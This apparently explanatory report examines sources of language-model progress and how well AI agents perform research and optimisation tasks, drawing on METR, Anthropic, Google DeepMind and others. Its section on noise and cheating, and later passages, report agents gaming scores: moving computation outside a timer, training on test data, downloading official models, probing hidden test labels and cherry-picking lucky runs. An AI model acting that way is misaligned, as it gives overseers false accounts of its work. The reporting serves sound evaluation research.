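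None of these experiments varied the training data. Ho compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software progress were tenfold a year, it would total about a millionfold over that period. Yet both models are transformers, and their designs don't seem different enough to explain such a large gain. Ho therefore thinks much of it came from better data, and says the researcher Beren Millidge has made the best version of this argument.

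Millidge argues that developers have moved from largely raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, that is aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. Filtering reduces how much of the training run goes on junk. Synthetic data can supply thousands of worked examples of a skill that web pages rarely demonstrate. Companies also buy problems and solutions from experts, and environments for reinforcement learning. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025.

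Distillation can save a follower a particularly large amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the BERT model's capability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

Some data improvements are hard to measure as saved compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes data quality (better demonstrations of skills the data already covers) from data coverage (demonstrations of skills that were missing). A model that has only seen finished spreadsheets learns something new from recordings of an expert building one. More compute spent on the old data might never have taught it the same skill, in which case the gain can't sensibly be expressed as saved compute.

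Ho isn't sure that better data can account for the measured rate of software progress, because several studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

Algorithms and scale could explain most of the progress in predicting text, while data explains much of the progress on benchmarks. Gundlach's results come within about a factor of three of the full 22,000-fold saving without any contribution from data, but that saving concerns how well models predict a fixed body of text. Millidge's argument for data is mainly about practical tasks and benchmarks, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with those results. For example, a set of expert mathematics solutions may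 barely help a model predict Wikipedia and still improve its mathematics score a great deal.

### A breakdown of the sources

Steven Byrnes attempts a fuller accounting in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, with five categories:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Byrnes guesses that these amount to less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the later gains from scaling it up. That is about 30% a year.
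- Techniques that let models handle long documents, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify.
- Optimisations for particular hardware. These take constant work, but they have a ceiling, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Better data, including human expert data and distillation.
- Changes such as reinforcement learning and the ability to process images, which Byrnes thinks "efficiency" describes poorly.

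Byrnes checks the scheme against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. On these figures, data is the largest contributor after excluding hardware, with about 45% of the remaining saving on a logarithmic scale. The factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, so they show only that the scheme is plausible.

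One commenter thought Byrnes underrated algorithms, and listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. One of these, an optimiser called Muon, may by itself roughly halve the compute needed. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their paper only covers the period up to mid-2023, before most of these techniques appeared.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) looked at more recent algorithms using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a set prediction error as fast as possible. With data and model size fixed, algorithmic progress was about 1.6-fold a year. That is faster than Byrnes's 30%, as one might expect when many people work on a single target, but far below Ho's best guess of tenfold for all software progress.

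### Experiments that vary the data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) provides the most direct comparison so far. It paired public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with public text collections from the same years. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier selected from a far larger web crawl. The resulting models were trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

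At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. Both figures are reasonably close to Byrnes's guesses for nanochat. The two effects looked largely independent, since adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

Measured in compute, however, the savings overlap a great deal. If the 12.0-fold saving from data and the 3.7-fold saving from the recipe were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. Changing both together saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. An analyst who changes the data first would credit it with 12.0-fold, which is 92% of the logarithmic gain, and leave 1.25-fold for the recipe. An analyst who starts with the recipe would credit it with 3.7-fold and leave about 4-fold for the data, which is 52% of the logarithmic gain. Data contributes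 more either way, but how much more depends on the order, so comparing 12.0 with 3.7 is less informative than it looks.

The result also depends on the benchmarks. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Much of that material probably helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, but a coding test could have favoured the Pile. The small scale is a bigger limitation. Many improvements to model recipes are meant to keep very large runs from failing, and that benefit can't show up in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

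Data filters, by contrast, may lose their value as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million word fragments from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text until performance levelled off or they ran out of compute.

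The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped a model of that size. Mohri and colleagues think that large models can distinguish junk from good text and still learn something from the junk, such as which words tend to occur together.

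Runs at several scales suggest that training on all 240 trillion tokens of an unfiltered Common Crawl collection could beat training on data from a standard filter once runs reach about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs have probably exceeded, or about six years of growth at four- or fivefold a year. If so, filtering still helps in current training runs, but its benefit should shrink over time as runs grow. A 12-fold saving measured on a tiny model is therefore a poor guide to what the same data would save in the largest models.

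### Reinforcement learning in an open model

Much of the recent progress came from post-training, which these experiments leave out. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide the best-documented open example in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 4.6% for the previous generation's model of the same size. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the score fell from 37.2% to 30.9%.

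A jump of 76 points without a bigger network suggests that training methods and data matter enormously for mathematics, but the comparison measures only the combined effect of many changes. Ettinger and colleagues changed nearly everything between the two generations. They built new pretraining data, added worked reasoning to a later stage of training, collected new examples of good answers and expanded the use of reinforcement learning. The new model also uses more compute per question because it is a reasoning model. The fourfold speedup of their reinforcement learning software doesn't help divide the gain either, because it measures how fast training ran, not what the model learned.

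A companion set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, makes it easier to study the effect of reinforcement learning separately. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model and removed tasks that overlapped with its earlier training data. They did this because, in studies of models with undisclosed training data, meaningless rewards had sometimes improved scores as much as rewards for correct answers. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions, and almost any further training led it to produce the answers. In that case, gains that seemed to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm would actually come from the data.

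### Why data and algorithms resist separation

The gains from reinforcement learning are also hard to divide between data and algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a collection of training tasks is useless without a method for training on them. The method also needs tasks, so if the two together add 40 points to a model's score, removing either one loses all 40. The pretrained model matters too, because training can only reinforce successes if the model already succeeds at some of the tasks. Forethought considers this a reason to suspect that reinforcement learning is itself a scale-dependent improvement, though nobody has measured it cleanly.

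Synthetic data can be counted as either data or an algorithmic improvement. The same commenter would count it as an algorithmic improvement, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its algorithm produced all of its training data, so crediting the data separately would make little sense. Byrnes instead counts synthetic text as data. Both choices are defensible, so two analysts who agree on every measurement could still credit quite different shares of progress to data and algorithms.

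Comparing released models does little to separate the effects of algorithms and data. Another commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched later open models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their training compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Settling the matter would require training Gopher's design on the other models' data and theirs on Gopher's.

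### What AI-run research could have produced

AI-run research can account only for the part of software progress that comes from new discoveries. Suppose a company's software appears three times as efficient as last year's when both are measured against an old reference design. The company then trains last year's recipe at this year's scale and finds that the recipe's advantage over the reference is 1.5 times what it was at last year's scale. That part of the gain comes from the larger run, so new discoveries account for the remaining factor of 2. AI systems can't have contributed more than that, however much of the year's research they did.

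If much of that remainder comes from data, AI-run experiments have a lot of room to contribute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, observed that many past improvements to pretraining data seem like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different versions of the data and keeping the version that works best. But most past gains drew on material that people had already made. Forethought expects progress to become harder once the data has to demonstrate skills beyond those of the best human experts, although reinforcement learning can already produce some data of that quality.

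Attributing gains from AI-generated training data requires the same care. Suppose human researchers design a procedure in which last year's model rewrites web pages as short lessons, and training on the lessons cuts the compute needed for a given score from 100 units to 70. That gain comes from human research, even though the model wrote the lessons. If AI agents then test fifty variations of the procedure and find one that cuts the compute needed to 60 units, the step from 70 to 60, a gain of about 1.17-fold, comes from AI-run research.

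## What AI systems achieve when the target is fixed

The best-documented discoveries by AI systems come from optimisation, where a person fixes the target and how to measure it, and the AI system decides what to try. This is AI-run experimentation, but it is easier than open-ended research, which also requires deciding which questions are worth asking.

### The optimisation cycle

The cycle starts with a working program and a score, such as the time the program takes to run. The AI system changes the program, runs the new version and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and then tries another change.

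*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that works this way but keeps a database of many programs instead of only the best one. An engineer supplies the starting program and the scoring code. The system puts some earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, Google's Gemini models write an edit, and the edited program goes into the database with its own score. Engineers can also add tests that need little compute to weed out broken programs before the more demanding tests begin.

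Quick and reliable scoring suits AI systems because they can produce suggestions almost without limit, and most of the suggestions are bad. If a program does the checking, a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to run, so an AI system can keep working at a success rate few people would put up with. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model, with a test run of about five minutes for each change. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 (3%), which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

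The system can also use the scores to choose its next attempt. *JAXBench* (2026) tested this on kernels, small programs that carry out a single operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to 144 attempts at each of five kernels for Google's TPU chips. When the attempts were independent, it wrote a correct program for only one of the five, and the average speedup over Google's compiler was 1.07-fold. When it could build on the results of earlier attempts, it succeeded on four, and the average rose to 2.43-fold. With additional context, it succeeded on all five and averaged 3.82-fold. Much of the improvement came from writing correct programs for more of the kernels, since the averages count a failure as no speedup.

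Much of AI research has no such score. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Checking a change to pretraining at full scale may cost millions of dollars in compute. This is one reason Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a model than at improving pretraining.

### Anthropic's training-speed task

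Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports intermediate results of 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5 and 34-fold for Opus 4.6. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

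Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all start from the same code. The comparison with people is less informative because the human figure covers at most a working day and doesn't show how far a person would get in a week. A 52-fold speedup is equivalent to nearly three successive 4-fold speedups.

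The task is part of a suite that Anthropic used to rule out a model's ability to dramatically speed up AI research, since a model that failed these tasks presumably lacked some of the skills required. Mythos Preview passed every threshold set at four or eight hours of human work and two of the three set at 40 hours. It missed the third, for writing a compiler, where it scored 77% and needed 90%. Anthropic concludes that it can no longer use the suite to rule out this ability.

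Passing such tests doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job. Anthropic judged, mainly from using Mythos Preview in daily work, that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, and a better scaffold can matter as much as a new generation of models. On a kernel task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one, compared with 399-fold for Mythos Preview.

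### Optimising what experts have already optimised

Experts have already worked extensively on companies' training code, so a fairer test starts from a program that is hard to improve. One such program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the GPT-2 training contest. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

In July 2026, METR used the contest to estimate an *expenditure horizon* for AI agents, which is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Its budget covers both the inference it uses to do the research and the compute for its experiments.

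To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates by 58% to match the contestants' reports. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500. The cost per 1% seems to have stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

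This price is probably too low because it leaves out the roughly 500 hours one contestant spent over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. Spread over that contestant's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours of direct work behind the average record in the interviews. Including this time could double the price.

METR then had six models try to improve on record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous access to 32 Nvidia H100 chips. METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table gives the results for the best two, including how the horizon changes with the assumed price of human work.

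| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup confirmed by re-running | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $150 an hour, a horizon of $3,300 equals about 22 hours of human work. But the horizons in the table depend heavily on the price of human work, which METR estimated from a few interviews and a model's guesses. If human work is cheap, both horizons fall to nearly zero and the two models switch order.

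In most runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, and METR suspects the agents ran many unnecessary ones because the chips were always available. A more frugal agent would reach the same speedup for less money. But that would barely change the horizon, because the agents' progress had nearly levelled off by the point where people would catch up.

METR asked the contest's maintainer which changes by the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were good enough to merge into the shared code. The maintainer would accept about 70% of them, but those changes account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves a gain of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8, which people could have produced for about $2,250, and about 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which people could have produced for about $1,250. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the way the program loads its data.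 Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and the maintainer thought they would be less useful for training other models.

Agents can speed up one training program 52-fold and another by about 1%, and most of that difference probably comes from the starting code. Frontier training code is presumably closer to record 78 than to the unoptimised program in Anthropic's test, so the NanoGPT result is the better guide to how much agents could speed it up. But both of METR's best models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may have longer horizons.

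### Why agents start fast and fall behind

If an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, it isn't obvious why a company couldn't run it ten times and beat the person on a budget of $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty explain this with a model in which possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. Agents pick faster for the same money, but can't reach above a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

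λ × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where λ is the share within the agents' reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds the remaining apples within reach. Both people and agents reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second.

Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with *r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1 for every $1,000 spent. Then agents or people working alone would find these shares:

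| Budget | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $5,000. With another $5,000, the same agents would find almost nothing new, because they have already found nearly everything they can. The best plan is to spend about $1,800 on agents and the rest on people.

In this model, crediting agents with everything they find also overstates their contribution. If the company spends $10,000 on agents and another $10,000 on people, together they find 78% of the apples. People alone would have found 63%, so the agents add only 15 points, even though they could have found 40% by themselves. With a larger human budget, the agents add even less, because people would eventually have picked the low apples too.

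A better AI model can achieve better results, so each new generation should bring a burst of progress, after which the pace falls back to that of human researchers. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with the usual assumption in forecasts that AI help makes researchers permanently faster. They note that the bursts would be hard to see because companies release AI models so often, and because people also use AI to speed up their own work, which their model leaves out.

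The evidence fits the model fairly well. METR's 2024 *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research tasks. Agents did better than people when each had two hours, but people gained more from extra time. The NanoGPT agents also made much of their progress early. But the newer models kept gaining about the same amount each time spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars. A firm limit on what they could reach should have made the gains shrink faster.

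Agents can also find further improvements after people make a discovery. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described two weeks of work by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to use as few training steps as possible, and may change the optimiser and related settings but not the model or the data. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Code set a record of 2,930 steps, 2% below the best human result of 2,990.

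Claude Code's record was a real gain from AI-run search, but the agents depended heavily on people's ideas. Claude Code set the record using Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimiser that another contestant had published. It found this method only after a restart led it to look at recent submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, but sometimes to enforce the rules or steer an agent away from a method it was stuck on.

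### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

AlphaEvolve provides an unusually clear example of an AI discovery being used to train a frontier model. Chips multiply large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the hardware. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing tile sizes in an important kernel used to train Gemini, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule.

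Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that users of the kernel needed. AlphaEvolve optimised its rule for choosing tile sizes on half of them, and the researchers tested it on the other half to check that it didn't work only for the shapes it was tuned on. The tile size changes the order of the calculation but not the mathematics, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. The new rule sped up the kernel by 23% on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google then adopted it in production.

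The step from 23% to 1% reflects how little of the training time this kernel takes up. If its share is *p* and its running time falls by 23%, total training time falls by 0.23 × *p*. Setting this equal to 1% gives

*p* = 0.01 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3%

A "23% speedup" could also mean that the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast. Its running time would then fall by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and its share of training time would be about 5.3%. The first reading fits Novikov's remark in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the running time improved by 23%. Under either reading, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

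Cutting training time by 1% lets the same chips do about 1% more training. Under the two-step scheme, this counts as extra training compute. When training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by 1% in less than three days. Doubling the amount of training the same chips can do would take about 69 successive 1% cuts.

Still, 1% of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, and AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. The white paper says it cut several months of work to days, while Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement says it cut weeks to days. If engineers would otherwise have found an equally good rule, AlphaEvolve's contribution was to deliver the 1% saving weeks or months earlier. Neither source reports a test of whether they would have.

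Another of AlphaEvolve's early results has a clearer counterfactual. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU chip, and the designers confirmed that the change was correct. But the software Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists larger and more varied gains. Google now uses the system regularly in designing TPUs. In two days, the system also found better rules for what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage), a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made one type of model about four times faster to train and run. Klarna's doubling for a whole training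 run is far more than 1%, but it's unclear how well the company had optimised its training beforehand, so the result doesn't show that a frontier company would gain as much. None of these cases includes a calculation like the one linking the Gemini kernel to the whole training run.

### How noise, cheating and selection inflate results

A program's running time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best scores will tend to keep lucky ones. If the standard deviation is 0.5%, the fastest of eight runs of identical code will on average look about 0.7% faster than the code really is, and the fastest of 160 about 1.3% faster.

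Mythos Preview did something similar in one of Anthropic's internal examples. After it had finished optimising a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them re-runs of identical code. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky 7.473 as a new best. The difference is 1.4%, about as large as the best agent's entire confirmed gain in METR's study.

The remedy is to time the winning program again in new runs that were not used to select it. Both versions also need to run on the same machine. METR gives an example from the speedrun in which the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on a contestant's hardware. The contestant's new version took 86.22 seconds on that hardware, which was slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the record code on the same machine. The maintainer therefore subtracted 0.52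 from the official time and entered 85.58.

Re-running a program can't reveal that it games the score, because the trick works every time. On Anthropic's training-speed task, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the test and moved the real computation there, so the timer measured little more than looking up the answer. On a forecasting task, it found the test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the top scores. METR saw agents try to cheat in early versions of its own test, so it put the timer and the scoring code in files the agents couldn't edit.

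Some tricks stay within the rules but have little value elsewhere. In METR's study, Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the model reached the target, which accounted for an estimated 0.55% speedup. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the model was close to the target. The maintainer rejected both tricks as brittle because they exploit the contest's exact target. Catching this kind of inflation requires knowing what the score is meant to measure.

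Models may also recall known solutions instead of finding them. In some earlier METR runs that started from record 12, set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named techniques from later records. METR left those runs out of its main results. It chose record 78 partly because it found no sign that any of the models could recall the records that followed.

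The measured gain also depends on the baseline. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write matrix-multiplication kernels for Nvidia's A100 chips. The kernels were 22.0% faster than the standard routine in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, but only 11.4% faster than Nvidia's own library after automatic tuning. A company already using the tuned library would gain only about half as much as one using the PyTorch routine.

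Published results also leave out most of the failures. METR (2026) examined the speedrun's first 77 records and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were fairly shallow changes, although one agent had noticed that the compiled code was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The records omit how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used and how closely people directed them, so readers can't tell whether the agents needed fewer resources than the contestants to make the same progress. Google DeepMind's list of successes has the same problem and also promotes a service that Google Cloud sells. Prime Intellect avoided much of this problem by releasing the logs of all its roughly 10,000 runs, including those from its unsuccessful search for new ideas.

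## What AI systems achieve when they choose the experiments

Optimisation leaves out much of what researchers do. Suppose a company's model does badly on long documents. Researchers first have to *choose a problem*, deciding that this fault deserves attention ahead of the others. They might then *propose a hypothesis*, such as that the training data contain too few long documents, and *design an informative experiment*, such as training two small models that differ only in their share of long documents. If one model scores two points higher, they have to *judge the result*, deciding whether the difference is more than luck and would also appear in a larger model.

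An AI system can be good at some of these tasks and bad at others, so it matters which ones people did in each study. So far, AI systems have done well when people supplied both the problem and a way to score the answer, and badly when people supplied only a question.

### Post-training from an existing recipe

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher asked Sol to find suitable training configurations, choose the chips, launch the training script and check that the run was working. Another OpenAI researcher said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

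OpenAI's Jason Liu clarified that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol itself. Sol adapted it to Luna and ran the job, which Liu thought would have taken two researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. That saving is useful, but people had supplied the problem and nearly all of the method, so this was closer to AI assistance than to AI-run experimentation.

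OpenAI showed the prompt with parts blacked out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the card's 81 pages don't mention the Luna episode. Outsiders therefore can't tell which settings Sol changed, how often people stepped in, or whether Luna turned out better than it would have with human-chosen settings.

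Anthropic has found that such claims tend to be overstated. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), a public test, leaves more of the decisions to the agent. The agent gets a small pretrained model, one benchmark to improve and ten hours on a single H100 chip, and has to work out the data and training method itself. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. The developers presumably had far more time and compute, but the agent had the easier goal of improving one benchmark, while the developers needed a model that was good at many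 things.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, one of the pretrained models, scores 4.5% before further training and 44.8% in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap. Sol's version did better than the official one at calling software functions (93.5% to 84.0%), where a program can check the answer, but much worse on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended replies (13.6% to 49.2%).

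Some of the agents in the original study cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the official version instead of training their own.

### Problems that come with a score

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project gave agents more room to form hypotheses. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a small model label pairs of chatbot replies by which was better, with many mistakes, and a larger model learn from those labels. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

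(student trained with weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained with correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would get the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and compute and model use that cost about $18,000. The agents came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings. They succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail.

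People still chose the problem, partly because it suited automation, and built the scoring system. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much as the researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). That is a little under 0.69, so a few words of human guidance increased the amount recovered by nearly 0.3.

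The comparison with people makes the agents look better than they were. The researchers were tuning known methods, and at eight hours a day they would have worked about 112 hours in total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the final test was no longer really unseen. Some retrained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct labels.

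For that reason, the results on new data are more informative than the 0.97. The best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, and the coding result was about double what people had managed. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78, so the best method may never have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a useful signal out of the larger model. The project therefore hasn't demonstrated a benefit to a production model, though one failed transfer doesn't show that such discoveries can't scale.

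In a smaller test, an outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task that depended on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. This is good evidence that the model can generate hypotheses, since it couldn't have read the answers. But the task was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback. Anthropic reports that the model missed the fifth insight because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little, drew overconfident conclusions and had a tight time limit.

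### Choosing experiments as well as the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model, and each allows up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

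Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding model under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A Researcher's compute multiplier is

compute the expert needed to reach a score / compute the Researcher needed to reach it

where the score is the lower of their two final results. If the expert finishes at a level after 40 hours that the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 2.

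Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models have therefore improved mostly in how soon they reach an expert's result, and much less in how far they get beyond it.

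An AI grader sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs had no new components either. By this standard, the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods and another 20% followed an existing recipe. On tasks this short, TasteVal measures skill at picking and combining known ideas.

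The experts were still better at telling a real gain from noise. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues, who work on a project called CRUX, tested agents on questions with no predefined score. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the researchers who wrote it grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

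The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to detect, without the correct answers, when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of credit for model use and further credit for chips. Each could also delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

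The agents managed all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

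However, on a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave one paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

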